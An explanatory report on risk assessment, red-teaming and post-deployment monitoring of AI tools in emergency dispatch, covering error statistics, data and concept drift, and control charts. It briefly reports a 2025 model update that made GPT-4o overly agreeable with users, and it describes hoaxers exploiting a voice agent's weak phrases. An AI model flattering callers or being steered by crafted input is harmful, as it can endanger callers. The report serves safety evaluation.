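# Risk assessment and red-teaming of AI in emergency services after deployment

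## AI tools in emergency services and the terms used to test them

Emergency services are the police, fire and ambulance services that people reach by calling a short number, such as 911 in the United States or 112 in Europe. The call goes to a centre where a call-taker questions the caller and a dispatcher sends help, though in many centres one person does both. These centres now use artificial intelligence (AI) to transcribe and translate what callers say, to flag probable cardiac arrests, to check how staff handled a call and to answer routine enquiries. Carey (2026) reported in *Survey* that 42% of American 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI.

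The term "AI" covers many kinds of tools in emergency services. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians for *From 911 to Hospital*, use it for systems that learn patterns from data, and use "automation" for machines and programs that follow a fixed procedure. They acknowledge that the distinction blurs because some products combine learned parts with written rules. It is still useful for testing, because a tester can read a written rule but mostly has to run a learned model on calls from frightened people with bad connections to find out how it handles them.

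### One call, from pick-up to arrival

The District of Columbia Fire and EMS Department's *Response Time Performance Measures* (2016) lists the targets that NFPA 1710, an American fire-service standard, sets for responding to 911 calls. Staff should answer within 15 seconds and, on a medical call that needs questioning, alert a crew within another 90. The crew then has 60 seconds to set off and 240 to arrive with a defibrillator. Services have to meet these times on 90% or 95% of calls. If each step takes the full time allowed, the defibrillator arrives 6 minutes and 45 seconds after the call reaches the centre. AI mostly works on the telephone part of this process, which covers the first 105 seconds and the conversation while the crew is driving.

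AI can be used before a person answers a 911 call. NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, a set of case studies from a US government telecommunications agency, describes software in New Orleans that sorts 911 calls about road crashes when every call-taker is busy. The software uses location to identify calls from the area of an incident that staff already know about.

When a call like the daughter's is answered in Copenhagen, the dispatcher asks "How can I help you?" and then checks whether the patient is conscious and how he is breathing, according to *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls*. A national priority tool recommends a response, ranging from an ambulance without sirens to a mobile unit with a physician. Speech recognition can transcribe the conversation as it happens, and software can translate it if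 the daughter speaks little English. New Orleans uses machine translation at the start of such calls, until a human interpreter joins.

Other software can then process the text. *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine* describes commercial systems that serve as a "second listener" by looking for signs of life-threatening illness, suggesting follow-up questions the dispatcher might miss, and writing the case notes. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that cardiac arrest was the condition studied most often. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a detector in Copenhagen that recalculates the probability of an arrest every second from everything said so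 far. When the probability passes a preset threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen, which the dispatcher can act on or ignore.

Supervisors used to review a sample of past calls. Software can now check calls for accuracy and against the centre's own procedures, and some of it does so during the call. In March 2025, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave the example of Hamilton County, Tennessee, where keywords in a live call alert a supervisor, who can then listen in.

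If the daughter had rung the centre's non-emergency number instead of 911, a voice agent might have answered. The centre for the Salt Lake Valley in Utah receives about 850,000 calls a year, of which some 600,000 are not emergencies. KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* gave 4 December 2026 as the launch date for an agent to take the routine calls. The agent's designers intend it to transfer any emergency to a live dispatcher immediately. In the NTIA case studies, the director of the centre in Monterey County, California, reported that an AI system received 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 of them without a call-taker. The director gave no figure for how many of those 2,920 calls were handled correctly.

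### What an error can do

The most useful way to sort these tools is by what happens to the caller when they go wrong.

Some errors delay help, such as a garbled address, a clumsy translation, or a cardiac arrest detector's failure to alert the dispatcher. *Outline and validation of a new dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation educational bundle* notes that each minute without chest compressions and defibrillation lowers the chance of survival, and that dispatchers recognise anywhere from 46% to 98% of arrests, depending on the study. Speed is a problem even where recognition is good. The American Heart Association's goal is a median of under 60 seconds, but the Swedish dispatchers in *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* took 113. So a detector that misses an arrest often leaves the patient roughly as well off as he would have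 been without it, unless the dispatcher has come to rely on it, in which case he is worse off.

Other errors can lead dispatchers to send the wrong help. Dispatchers choose between police, fire, ambulance and, in some cities, mental health workers, and software that flags calls for one of these services can flag a call for the wrong one. The Policing Project's *Rethinking Response Part One* points out that police who arrive at a mental health crisis bring the possibility of arrest and force. The opposite mistake would send an unarmed team to a violent scene. Denver, which has a team of behavioural health staff and paramedics, first ran its software only on past calls, where errors could not hurt anyone.

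Help may also not come at all if a voice agent misunderstands a call, or if a tool wrongly suggests sending a caller to a nurse line (a telephone service for people judged not to need an ambulance at once). A person listening to the same call as a transcription tool may catch its errors, but there may be nobody listening when a voice agent mistakes a stroke for a billing question.

Ambulance crews are also sent out urgently to patients who turn out not to need it. In *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers*, Salminen, Kaartinen and colleagues (2023) followed 6,416 ambulance dispatches in Finland and found that only 29% of the 2,341 urgent ones were still judged urgent once the crew saw the patient. They list the consequences as expense, crashes, tired crews, and ambulances that are unavailable to other patients. Finnish dispatchers work through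 a fixed set of questions, with no learned model involved, so the figure reflects caution that was already in the system, some of it deliberate. An AI tool that produces more alerts adds to that caution.

One tool can make several of these errors. With a lower threshold, a cardiac arrest detector misses fewer arrests but sends more crews to people who have fainted.

### Counting errors in 10,000 calls

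The standard measures are easiest to see with invented numbers. Take 10,000 calls, of which 100 are true emergencies, and a system that flags calls it rates as emergencies:

| | True emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 297 | 387 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,603 | 9,613 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the system flags (90 of 100, or 90%). Specificity is the share of other calls that it does not flag (9,603 of 9,900, or 97%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged calls that are true emergencies (90 of 387, or 23%).

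So the system is wrong on about 3 calls in 100, and more than three-quarters of its alerts are false. Nothing has gone wrong with the arithmetic. There are 99 times as many ordinary calls as emergencies, and a 3% error rate on the big group yields more alerts than a 90% success rate on the small one. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* gives the general formula, in which prevalence is the share of calls that are true emergencies:

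$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

If the same system were used on a line where 1,000 calls in 10,000 are emergencies, its positive predictive value would rise to 77%. Because this value depends on prevalence, a buyer cannot assume that a figure from another city will apply locally. Sensitivity and specificity stay broadly stable when prevalence changes, according to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*. To get half its alerts right on the original 10,000 calls, the system would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

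Overall accuracy is misleading here, because a system that never flagged anything would be right on 99% of the calls, a higher score than this system's, while missing every emergency. "False-positive rate" can also mislead. It means the share of ordinary calls that the system flags (3% in the example), but a reader may easily take it for the share of alerts that are false (77%). *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, which deals with the same confusion in drug safety, recommends also reporting the expected number of false alerts, which is probably the most informative figure for a dispatch centre.

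The Copenhagen detector's results show that the invented numbers are plausible. It processed 169,049 calls, including 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests, with a sensitivity of 85.0%, a specificity of 97.4% and a positive predictive value of 17.8%. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had followed every alert in the trial, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on full cardiac arrest responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest. Whether recognising those arrests justifies the extra responses depends on how many ambulances the city has to spare.

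These figures all depend on ground truth, meaning what was actually wrong with the patient, which has to be established later and can be established in more than one way. Blomberg and colleagues used the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry. *The accuracy of medical dispatch* (Bohm and Kurland, 2018) found that studies of stroke calls mostly relied on the hospital's diagnosis, and studies of call priority on what paramedics saw at the scene. These can differ even when both are correct, because a patient may get better or worse on the way to hospital.

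Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. Researchers calculate these rates in two ways. The system in the example missed 10 emergencies, so its under-triage rate is 10% as a share of the 100 true emergencies, but 0.1% as a share of the 9,613 calls it left unflagged. In Bohm and Kurland's review, the under-triage figure for London's air ambulance matches the first calculation and a Swiss figure matches the second. Salminen and colleagues reported 3% under-triage in Finland by dividing 126 missed cases by all the non-urgent dispatches. Those 126 cases were 15% of the patients who were truly urgent.

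Readers therefore need to know what a low under-triage rate is a percentage of, but knowing this isn't enough to judge whether the rate is good enough. American trauma surgeons recommend 5–10% under-triage and 30–50% over-triage for injured patients in the field, but *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* found no agreed levels for dispatch. For AI triage tools in primary care, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports under-triage from 2% to 17.2%, though the lowest figure may be partly due to a stricter definition that counted only harmful cases.

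### Four ways of looking for failure

People often use "risk assessment", "monitoring", "red-teaming" and "incident investigation" as if they were one activity. They turn up different things.

Risk assessment means listing what could go wrong with a tool, how likely each failure is and how serious the consequences could be. It can cover failures that have never happened and that nobody could safely stage, such as the loss of the speech recogniser across a whole region during a flood. CISA advises centres to carry out a risk assessment that covers data access and cybersecurity. For the Salt Lake Valley agent, an assessor would probably begin with the hand-off to a dispatcher and ask what happens if the caller never uses a word that sounds like an emergency, or if every dispatcher is busy. However, an assessor can only list failures that someone has thought of, and the likelihoods are often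 guesses.

Monitoring means measuring the system and its effects while it is in use. It shows how often events occur, including mundane ones. During the Copenhagen trial, the centre received 226,130 calls, but the detector processed only three-quarters of them because it was down for the rest. Attempts to fool the model would not have revealed this, because the model worked properly whenever it ran. Monitoring is poor at detecting problems that affect rare kinds of callers, because averages hide them, and errors that staff at the centre cannot see.

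Red-teaming is an organised attempt to make a system fail, by people or software acting as hostile, confused or unusual users. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a small exercise close to this, though they do not call it red-teaming. In September 2025 Court and Downing visited an Ohio 911 centre whose text-message service advertised translation from 55 languages. Two colleagues tested it in their own languages, Arabic and Nepali, with phrases from real text messages. The service was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use for texting, and it recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, while most local speakers text in Latin letters. A desk assessment could easily have counted both languages as covered. Monitoring might not have helped much either, because the centre had no continuing evaluation and a dispatcher who sees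 a poor translation beside the original usually cannot read the original. Two testers on one visit can show that a fault exists, but not how many callers will meet it.

Incident investigation finds causes by starting from a known failure and working backwards through the recording, the transcript, the alert log and the dispatcher's actions. One study in Lee and colleagues' review examined the errors of a cardiac arrest detector already in service. The detector had missed about 15% of arrests, which monitoring could have measured. But the study also linked the misses to misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers who reported normal breathing, and language barriers, all of which a centre can act on. An investigation begins only when somebody notices a failure, however. If a voice agent wrongly reassures a caller who then drives himself to hospital and never complains, the centre will not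 know to investigate.

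## Why a system that passed its tests can fail later

A centre could assess a tool's risks and try to break it before launch, and leave it at that. The argument for doing these things again once the tool is in use goes roughly as follows:

1. A test shows how one version of the software performed on one set of calls, with staff using it in one particular way.
2. After launch the calls, the software and the staff's habits all change.
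3. Some of those changes make errors more common or more harmful, and it is hard to tell beforehand which ones will.
4. So a centre that wants to know how well the tool works now has to test it again.

Few people would dispute that a test covers only what the testers ran, and plenty of evidence shows that conditions change after testing. There is more room to disagree about how often those changes do harm and how much testing is worth a centre's time.

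### When the calls change

Let x stand for everything the system receives about a call, such as the caller's words and location, and y for the ground truth, such as whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. P(x) then describes how common each kind of call is, and P(y|x) how likely an arrest is, given a call of that kind. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, a study of emergency department admissions during COVID-19, defines data drift as a change in P(x) between a time t and a later time t′, and concept drift as a change in P(y|x):

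$$\text{data drift: } P_t(x) \neq P_{t'}(x) \qquad\qquad \text{concept drift: } P_t(y \mid x) \neq P_{t'}(y \mid x)$$

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that only one of the two changes at a time. That makes the statistics easier, but an epidemic will usually change both.

Either kind of drift can raise the error rate of software that nobody has touched. If f(x) is the system's output for a call x, its error rate at time t is

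$$R_t = \sum_x P_t(x)\, P_t\big(y \neq f(x) \mid x\big)$$

and freezing the model only fixes f. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector catches 90% of arrests when the caller speaks the local language well and 60% when the caller struggles with it. If the second group grows from 5% to 20% of arrests because new migrants have arrived, overall sensitivity falls from 88.5% to 84%, although the detector treats each caller exactly as before. With a language that is new to the software the drop could be much larger. A pilot described in EENA's *Detecting out-of-hospital cardiac arrest using artificial intelligence*, from the European emergency number association, involved developing separate models for French and Italian.

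Epidemics change who calls and what they can report. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that 911 operators in King County, Washington, received fewer calls about heart complaints during the pandemic, and that fewer bystanders saw the cardiac arrests that happened in public. A system that detects cardiac arrest from witnesses' descriptions has less information when nobody saw the arrest. Changes in calls can also be hard to measure. *Trends in reasons for emergency calls during the COVID-19 crisis* describes a study in Gironde, France, that used a model to classify 255,556 call reports from 2020, but the model had been validated on reports from 2019, before the pandemic.

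In *dashi*, a paper named after their software for detecting shifts in data, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) compared dispatchers' notes on 2,574,230 medical incidents in the Valencia region of Spain from 2014 to 2025. The notes changed abruptly at the end of 2014, because the service changed its protocols and record system, and again in March 2020. Notes from warm months also differed recognisably from those from cold months, so a test that ran from October to March would give a centre little evidence of how a system would perform in a heatwave. When the researchers trained models to predict a threat to life from the notes, those trained only on the earliest period performed worst on later years.

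Concept drift is harder to see, because callers can describe the same symptoms while the likely outcome changes. "Fever and a cough" meant something different in April 2020 than it did a year earlier. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) give a less obvious example from Nanning, China, in *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives*. They trained a model on 28,332 calls about suspected heart and breathing emergencies from 2021 to 2024, and tested it on 10,191 calls from 2025. The median age was 68 in both periods, and callers reported breathlessness, fainting and chest pain in nearly the same proportions. But the share of patients who turned out to be critically ill fell from 35.3% to 24.2%.

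That overall share is the average of P(y|x) across all calls. If the mix of calls stays the same and the average falls, P(y|x) must have fallen for at least some calls. In Nanning the mix shifted slightly towards convulsions and second-hand reports, which Li and colleagues class as signs of high risk, so the shift would be expected to raise the average. The same description therefore probably implied less danger in 2025 than before, or crews had begun to record danger differently, which would affect the model in the same way.

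The model still ranked patients fairly well, placing a critical patient above a non-critical one about 81% of the time. But its probabilities were much too high. Judging from the calibration figures, only about 22% of patients given a 50% risk were critical. Li and colleagues attribute this both to the fall in critical cases and to a weighting they had used in training to make the model more sensitive. A centre that sends an advanced crew whenever the predicted risk passes a fixed threshold would have sent more advanced crews per critical patient than in earlier years.

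### When the software or its users change

Many newer tools run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which another company hosts and can alter. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents of nine companies that sell access to such models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over nineteen months. Eight of the nine companies publish release notes, but only two flag changes that matter for safety, and none lets outsiders verify that the model answering them is the one described in the company's safety report. One person did the scoring, and a dispatch centre could negotiate terms that give it more information than a company publishes. Without such terms, and without any change by the centre, a voice agent that used to transfer every caller who mentioned chest pain could start asking questions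 first.

A company's own tests may miss a problem. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too eager to agree with users, and it later wrote that its offline evaluations "generally looked good" before release. On an emergency line, such a model might agree with a caller who is sure their symptoms are only indigestion. Average scores can also hide failures on particular kinds of task. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 programming tasks on seven versions of Anthropic's Claude and found that login and database code stayed reliable, while tasks with strict formatting rules often broke. Dispatch software that expects an address in a fixed format could break in the same way. One database function passed every test one day and failed one the next, under the same model name. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change to the model,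 but they ran each task only three to five times, so the failure may have been chance.

Some suppliers present constant change as a benefit. CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, wrote that each use of the cardiac arrest software piloted in Copenhagen and Seattle helps to fine-tune it. If that is literally true, dispatchers are always using a slightly newer version than the one that was tested.

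Staff can also change how they use a system, which testing the software alone would not reveal. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework mostly by Google employees, points out that people go on adapting how they use a model well after they have learned the basics. In the earlier example, a system produces 90 correct alerts and 297 false ones in 10,000 calls. Dispatchers might act on nearly every alert in the first month. If the false alerts wear them down until they act on only two correct alerts in three, the system helps in 60 emergencies instead of 90, while its measured sensitivity is still 90%. Dispatchers who come to trust the system too much listen less carefully when no alert appears, so they are more likely to overlook the 10 emergencies that it misses.

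A tool can also end up doing work that nobody approved it for. *TRIDENT* (2025) describes a design for sorting emergency calls from speakers with Caribbean accents. The system would decide only which calls dispatchers see first, and leave clinical triage to trained staff. But when a hurricane brings more calls than the staff can answer, the tool is doing triage, because the order of the queue largely decides who gets help.

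Hostile callers are a special case because they can choose their inputs to exploit a weakness. Someone who finds a weakness that only one ordinary caller in 100,000 would trigger can use it on every call and tell others about it. For example, a hoaxer might learn which phrases make a voice agent pass a false report straight to police dispatch. Red-teaming from the previous year offers reassurance only about the tricks that testers knew at the time.

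### London, 1992

A dispatch system without AI shows how much a change in working methods can matter. On 26 October 1992 the London Ambulance Service, which took 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day, switched fully to a computer system that tracked ambulances and proposed which one to send. Over the next two days ambulances came late, or several came to the same patient, and callers' average wait for an answer peaked at around ten minutes. On 28 October the Health Secretary blamed "exceptional circumstances", according to the parliamentary record, Hansard (1992).

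The official *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (South West Thames Regional Health Authority, 1993) found little exceptional about the demand. The service carried fewer emergency patients on each of the two days than on an average day that October. After adjusting for repeat calls, the report found that call volume was only 6% above normal. No one had made a relevant change to the software in the weeks before.

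The managers had changed how staff used the dispatch system. Until then, staff had printed each call on paper, worked in three separate divisions and overridden the computer when its choice looked wrong. On 26 October the managers took away the paper, ran all of London as one area, rearranged the control room and told staff to use only the ambulances the system proposed. The system needed near-perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. It had never had this, because crews pressed the wrong buttons and radio messages got lost, but staff had been able to correct the errors by hand.

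Staff could still cope early that morning, when there were few calls. As calls increased, the system accumulated wrong locations and sent the wrong ambulances. It generated a message for each discrepancy and further messages when those went unanswered, which slowed the computer and pushed older messages off the top of the screen. Frustrated crews may have reported their status even less reliably, and patients called back to ask where their ambulance was. The inquiry concluded that the computer had done "what it had been designed to do". No coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death.

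The failure on 4 November had a more ordinary cause. The system froze shortly after 2 a.m., when the service had gone back to printing calls. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in code that took up a little of the server's memory each time the system sent out a vehicle and never released that memory. The inquiry thought conventional testing would probably have missed this, because the memory took weeks of live use to fill. The standby server did not take over, and nobody had tested whether it would when the service was using printers.

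London's system never passed a full set of tests, so it is not a clear example of a system that passed its tests and then failed. According to Hansard (1992) for 6 November, the developers tested the component parts on dummy data. The inquiry found that nobody had tested the whole system and that 81 known problems were still open at launch, including 46 that the ambulance service had graded as harmful to the service patients would get. Better testing before launch would probably have prevented much of the October failure. The November fault is stronger evidence for repeated testing, because a change introduced it after the system was already in use, so no earlier test could have found it.

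### Is it worth the trouble?

A model that nobody alters may keep working well for years. The Copenhagen cardiac arrest detector was about as accurate in its trial as in earlier tests. *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* reports only a modest decline when researchers applied a COVID-19 prediction tool to 2,892 new patients at the hospitals where they had first validated it. The exception was positive predictive value, which fell further as deaths and ventilation became rarer. In Valencia, the models did better on calls from 2020 than on calls from other years, whichever years they were trained on. Fernández-Narro and colleagues think this is because lockdown removed many of the varied injuries and routine calls. Other models get worse over time. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, a sepsis model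 missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms per 100 patients about eight years later.

So drift is a poor guide to harm, and a centre that treated every shift in its calls as a fault would waste a lot of effort. The centre still needs to test, since these researchers learned that their models were stable by testing them. A run of good results is a reason to test less often, at least until something changes.

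Checking a system after deployment takes staff time, which is a serious objection for centres that are short of staff. If one call in 100 is an emergency, a reviewer who listens again to 500 random calls will spend 50 hours, at six minutes a call, and find about five emergencies. That is far too few to tell a sensitivity of 90% from one of 70%. But the objection applies mainly to random review. It takes much less time to rerun a regression test set (stored test calls, including past failures) after an update, or to match the system's alerts against a cardiac arrest registry that somebody else already keeps.

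Frequent checks also raise false alarms of their own. If each check has a probability α of signalling a problem when there is none, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k checks is

$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^k$$

With α at 5%, a centre that checks every quarter has a 19% chance of a false alarm in a year. With weekly checks the chance is 93%, and if the centre checks ten groups of callers separately each week, it should expect 26 false alarms a year. Statistical methods can limit the total, but Chishti and colleagues note that thresholds that produce fewer false alarms also miss more faults. If a false alarm leads a centre to switch off a working detector for a week, the centre loses whatever benefit it provided. Supervisors who get a false warning every fortnight will probably stop reading the warnings.

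### On a schedule or after an event

Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. A centre that makes a plan can test on fixed dates or after events such as a new software version or an outbreak.

Fixed test dates are easy to put in a contract and do not depend on anyone noticing a change, but they can delay detection. With quarterly tests, a fault that begins on a random day runs for about six and a half weeks on average before the next test, and a fault that comes and goes between two tests may never show up. A short heatwave could easily fall between tests. Comparing results from different dates can also mislead if it ignores the season, since Valencia's calls in July would look different from those in January every year.

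Reviews triggered by an event happen sooner than scheduled ones when the event is visible. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for AI providers. A marked change in what a model can do or refuses to do would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as its instructions or filters would require a logged disclosure. Fernández-Narro and colleagues recommend an urgent review after a sudden shift in the data, with limits on automated use until the system is safe again. They recommend periodic retraining for gradual trends.

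Triggers for retesting miss changes that nobody announces or measures, such as a silent update or a dispatcher's growing habit of ignoring alerts. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues doubt that complaints and serious incidents are enough on their own. A trigger based on measurement also can't prompt a test until the measurement is made. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares scheduled retraining with drift-triggered changes on loan data, but it evaluates once a year and applies each change from the following year, which would be too slow for a dispatch centre. It therefore seems sensible to test after every known change, and also on a slower regular schedule to catch changes nobody knows about.

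A dispatch centre also has to decide what to do with the tool while it waits to be retested. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an AI agent as soon as the provider releases a new model version, and reinstating it only after fresh validation. Suspension is itself risky if the centre has come to depend on the tool. For high-risk uses, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow mode, in which the system runs on live work and its outputs are recorded but not acted on. A centre could keep the old version in service while running the new one in shadow mode on the same calls. This requires a provider that lets customers stay on a fixed version, and Abraham and Bucknall found that five of the nine providers they examined documented a way to do so.

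## Detecting drift and failure in live data

Between tests, a centre can learn a good deal from records its systems already produce. Alert counts and downtime are available the same day, but they do not show whether the system was right about a particular caller. Checking that requires ground truth, which may come from a registry or hospital weeks later, or never. Fast and slow methods catch different faults, so a centre needs both.

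### Alerts, downtime and overrides

Counts go up and down every week for no particular reason. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, helps to separate this ordinary variation from a change that needs explaining. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend such charts for AI in hospitals. The simplest is the Shewhart chart, which plots one figure per period and raises an alarm when the figure leaves the band

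$$\mu_0 \pm L\sigma_0$$

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation from a period when the system was working well, and L is usually 3.

The Copenhagen cardiac arrest detector produced 5,847 alerts in 16 months, or about 84 a week. If alerts occur independently, the standard deviation is about 9, and a range of three standard deviations either side of the average runs from 57 to 111. A software update that doubled the alerts would show up in the first week, and a crash that stopped them would show up within a day or two on a daily chart. A weekly count would fall outside the range by chance about once in seven years. A real centre would get more of these false alarms unless it allowed for seasons and holidays.

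An alert chart is nearly useless, though, for detecting missed emergencies. The detector processed calls for about 69 confirmed arrests a month. If its sensitivity fell from 85% to 75%, it would miss seven more patients a month, but the weekly count would drop by fewer than two alerts out of 84.

A centre can easily track downtime by charting the share of incoming calls that the system processed, which was 75% in Copenhagen. Blomberg and colleagues report that the outages affected cardiac arrest calls and other calls equally, so a sensitivity of 85% on the processed calls means the system detected about 64% of all the arrests that callers reported. A buyer who is told only the 85% figure will expect the system to detect more arrests than it does.

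*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, suggests further signals: clusters of staff overrides, near misses, IT tickets and changes in how long staff take to deal with an output. Overrides are the hardest of these to interpret, because the rate can change when the system gets worse or when the staff do. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, had eight readers at two British hospital trusts accept or reject an AI's findings on 180 chest X-rays each, over ten sessions. Agreement with the AI stayed level at one trust and rose from about 70% to just over 80% at the other. The readers at the second trust may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have stopped checking it, and without ground truth the researchers could not tell which. A dispatch centre whose override rate is falling has the same problem,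 and would have to find out whether dispatchers are also following more of the false alerts.

### Comparing new calls with old ones

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of calls could plausibly have come from the same source. The null hypothesis is that there has been no data drift. Dolin and colleagues describe a version that works with almost any measure of distance between two sets of data:

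1. Software turns each call into numbers and measures the distance between, say, last March's calls and this March's.
2. It pools all the calls, shuffles them and splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. It measures the distance between the random groups, and repeats the shuffle perhaps 1,000 times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a distance at least as large as the real one. If it is below 5%, the centre concludes that its calls have changed.

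The test doesn't require knowing what was wrong with any caller, so a centre can run it as soon as it has enough new calls. It can work on sound as well as text. *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection* applied a similar distance measure to recordings of coughs and monitored that measure for jumps.

The test cannot distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one. In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) ran a model in the background of an Amsterdam emergency department for a year. The model predicted which blood cultures would be positive, and doctors could not see its predictions. The share of patients admitted to hospital drifted outside its control limits, but the model's performance stayed within its own. This is limited reassurance because the performance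 limits were wide. The model's monthly ranking score varied between 0.68 and 0.86 without an alarm, so a fall from the average of 0.78 to 0.70 could have gone unnoticed.

Harm can also occur with no visible change in the inputs, which is worse. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a simulation with a mental health classifier in which precision (positive predictive value) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, while none of the monitors that worked without ground truth gave a reliable signal. These monitors did raise some alarms, but the alarms bore no relation to the size of the drift. With 22 features to check at each step, a few crossed the threshold by chance even before the drift began. This is only one simulation, but the problem is general because a test on P(x) cannot detect a change confined to P(y|x).

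### Adding up small deviations

A Shewhart chart treats every week separately, so a small but lasting change can go unnoticed for a long time. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds the deviations together. To detect a rise, it tracks

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + (x_t - \mu_0) - k\big), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

where x_t is this week's figure and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half the change that the centre wants to detect. The chart raises an alarm when S_t passes a limit h.

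Suppose the Copenhagen alerts rose from 84 a week to 93. A Shewhart chart would take 44 weeks on average to raise an alarm. With an allowance (k) of 4.5 and an alarm limit (h) of 45, the cumulative sum would grow by about 4.5 a week and reach the limit in roughly ten weeks, with no more false alarms than the Shewhart chart. The cumulative sum method needs a trustworthy baseline, and Dolin and colleagues note that the centre has to restart the chart after each alarm.

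CUSUM charts are more valuable once a centre has ground truth, because they can then track errors directly. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on surgical outcomes, gives the weights for events that either happen or do not. If θ₀ is the acceptable share of arrests that a detector misses and θ₁ the share that should cause alarm, then

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + W_t), \qquad W_t = \begin{cases} \log(\theta_1/\theta_0) & \text{if the detector missed arrest } t \\ \log\big((1-\theta_1)/(1-\theta_0)\big) & \text{if it caught arrest } t \end{cases}$$

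With θ₀ at 15% and θ₁ at 25%, each miss adds 0.51 to the sum and each catch subtracts 0.13. While the detector misses 15% of arrests, the sum tends to fall back towards zero. If it misses 25%, the sum grows by about 0.034 per arrest on average, so it takes about 90 arrests to reach a limit of 3. Six misses in a row would also take it from zero to that limit. A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays detection.

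*Debate*, a paper on how best to monitor surgeons, explains why the sum never goes below zero. If it could, a surgeon with a long run of good results would build up credit, and the chart would take longer to react when the results turned bad. The paper also adjusts the weights for how difficult each case was. If p_t is the chance of a miss that the centre would expect on call t, and R is the increase in the odds that it wants to detect, the weights become

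$$W_t = \begin{cases} \log\dfrac{R}{1-p_t+Rp_t} & \text{for a miss} \\[2ex] \log\dfrac{1}{1-p_t+Rp_t} & \text{for a catch} \end{cases}$$

With R at 2, a missed arrest adds 0.60 to the sum if the detector had a 10% chance of missing it, but only 0.36 if that chance was 40%. This keeps a month with unusually many difficult calls from setting off an alarm by itself. But adjusting for language can hide an injustice. If a detector has always missed 40% of arrests when the caller speaks little of the local language, those misses are part of the expected rate and will never set off an alarm. A centre that adjusts for language also needs a fixed minimum sensitivity for each group.

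Luis and colleagues applied risk-adjusted charts to the AI's findings instead of its errors, so they did not need ground truth. They estimated how often each product should report each abnormality, given the patient's age and sex, and looked for a doubling or halving of the odds. They set the limits by simulating 5,000 runs with no change, so that about 5% would raise a false alarm. On 898 X-rays from one trust, the charts signalled for four findings across two products. Some of those signals may be due to chance, because the researchers ran many charts without correcting for how many they ran. The suppliers did not update either product during the study, so there was no known change to test the charts against. The study shows that hospitals can run such charts, but not how well the charts detect real faults.

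### Monitoring as a series of hypothesis tests

Dolin and colleagues argue in their position paper that most monitoring of medical AI is manual, sporadic and reactive, and that by the time clinicians notice a decline it may already have harmed patients. They want monitoring to consist of formal tests with known error rates. A centre would test first for changes in the data, and then for a drop in performance. If M is a measure such as sensitivity, the performance test compares

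$$H_0:\; M_{t_0} - M_{t_1} \le \tau \qquad \text{with} \qquad H_1:\; M_{t_0} - M_{t_1} > \tau$$

where t₀ is before deployment, t₁ is after it, and τ is the largest drop that the centre would tolerate. A companion test checks whether M has fallen below an absolute minimum. Another marks each prediction as right or wrong and compares where the errors fall, which can reveal that a system has become worse for one kind of patient and better for another while its average stays the same.

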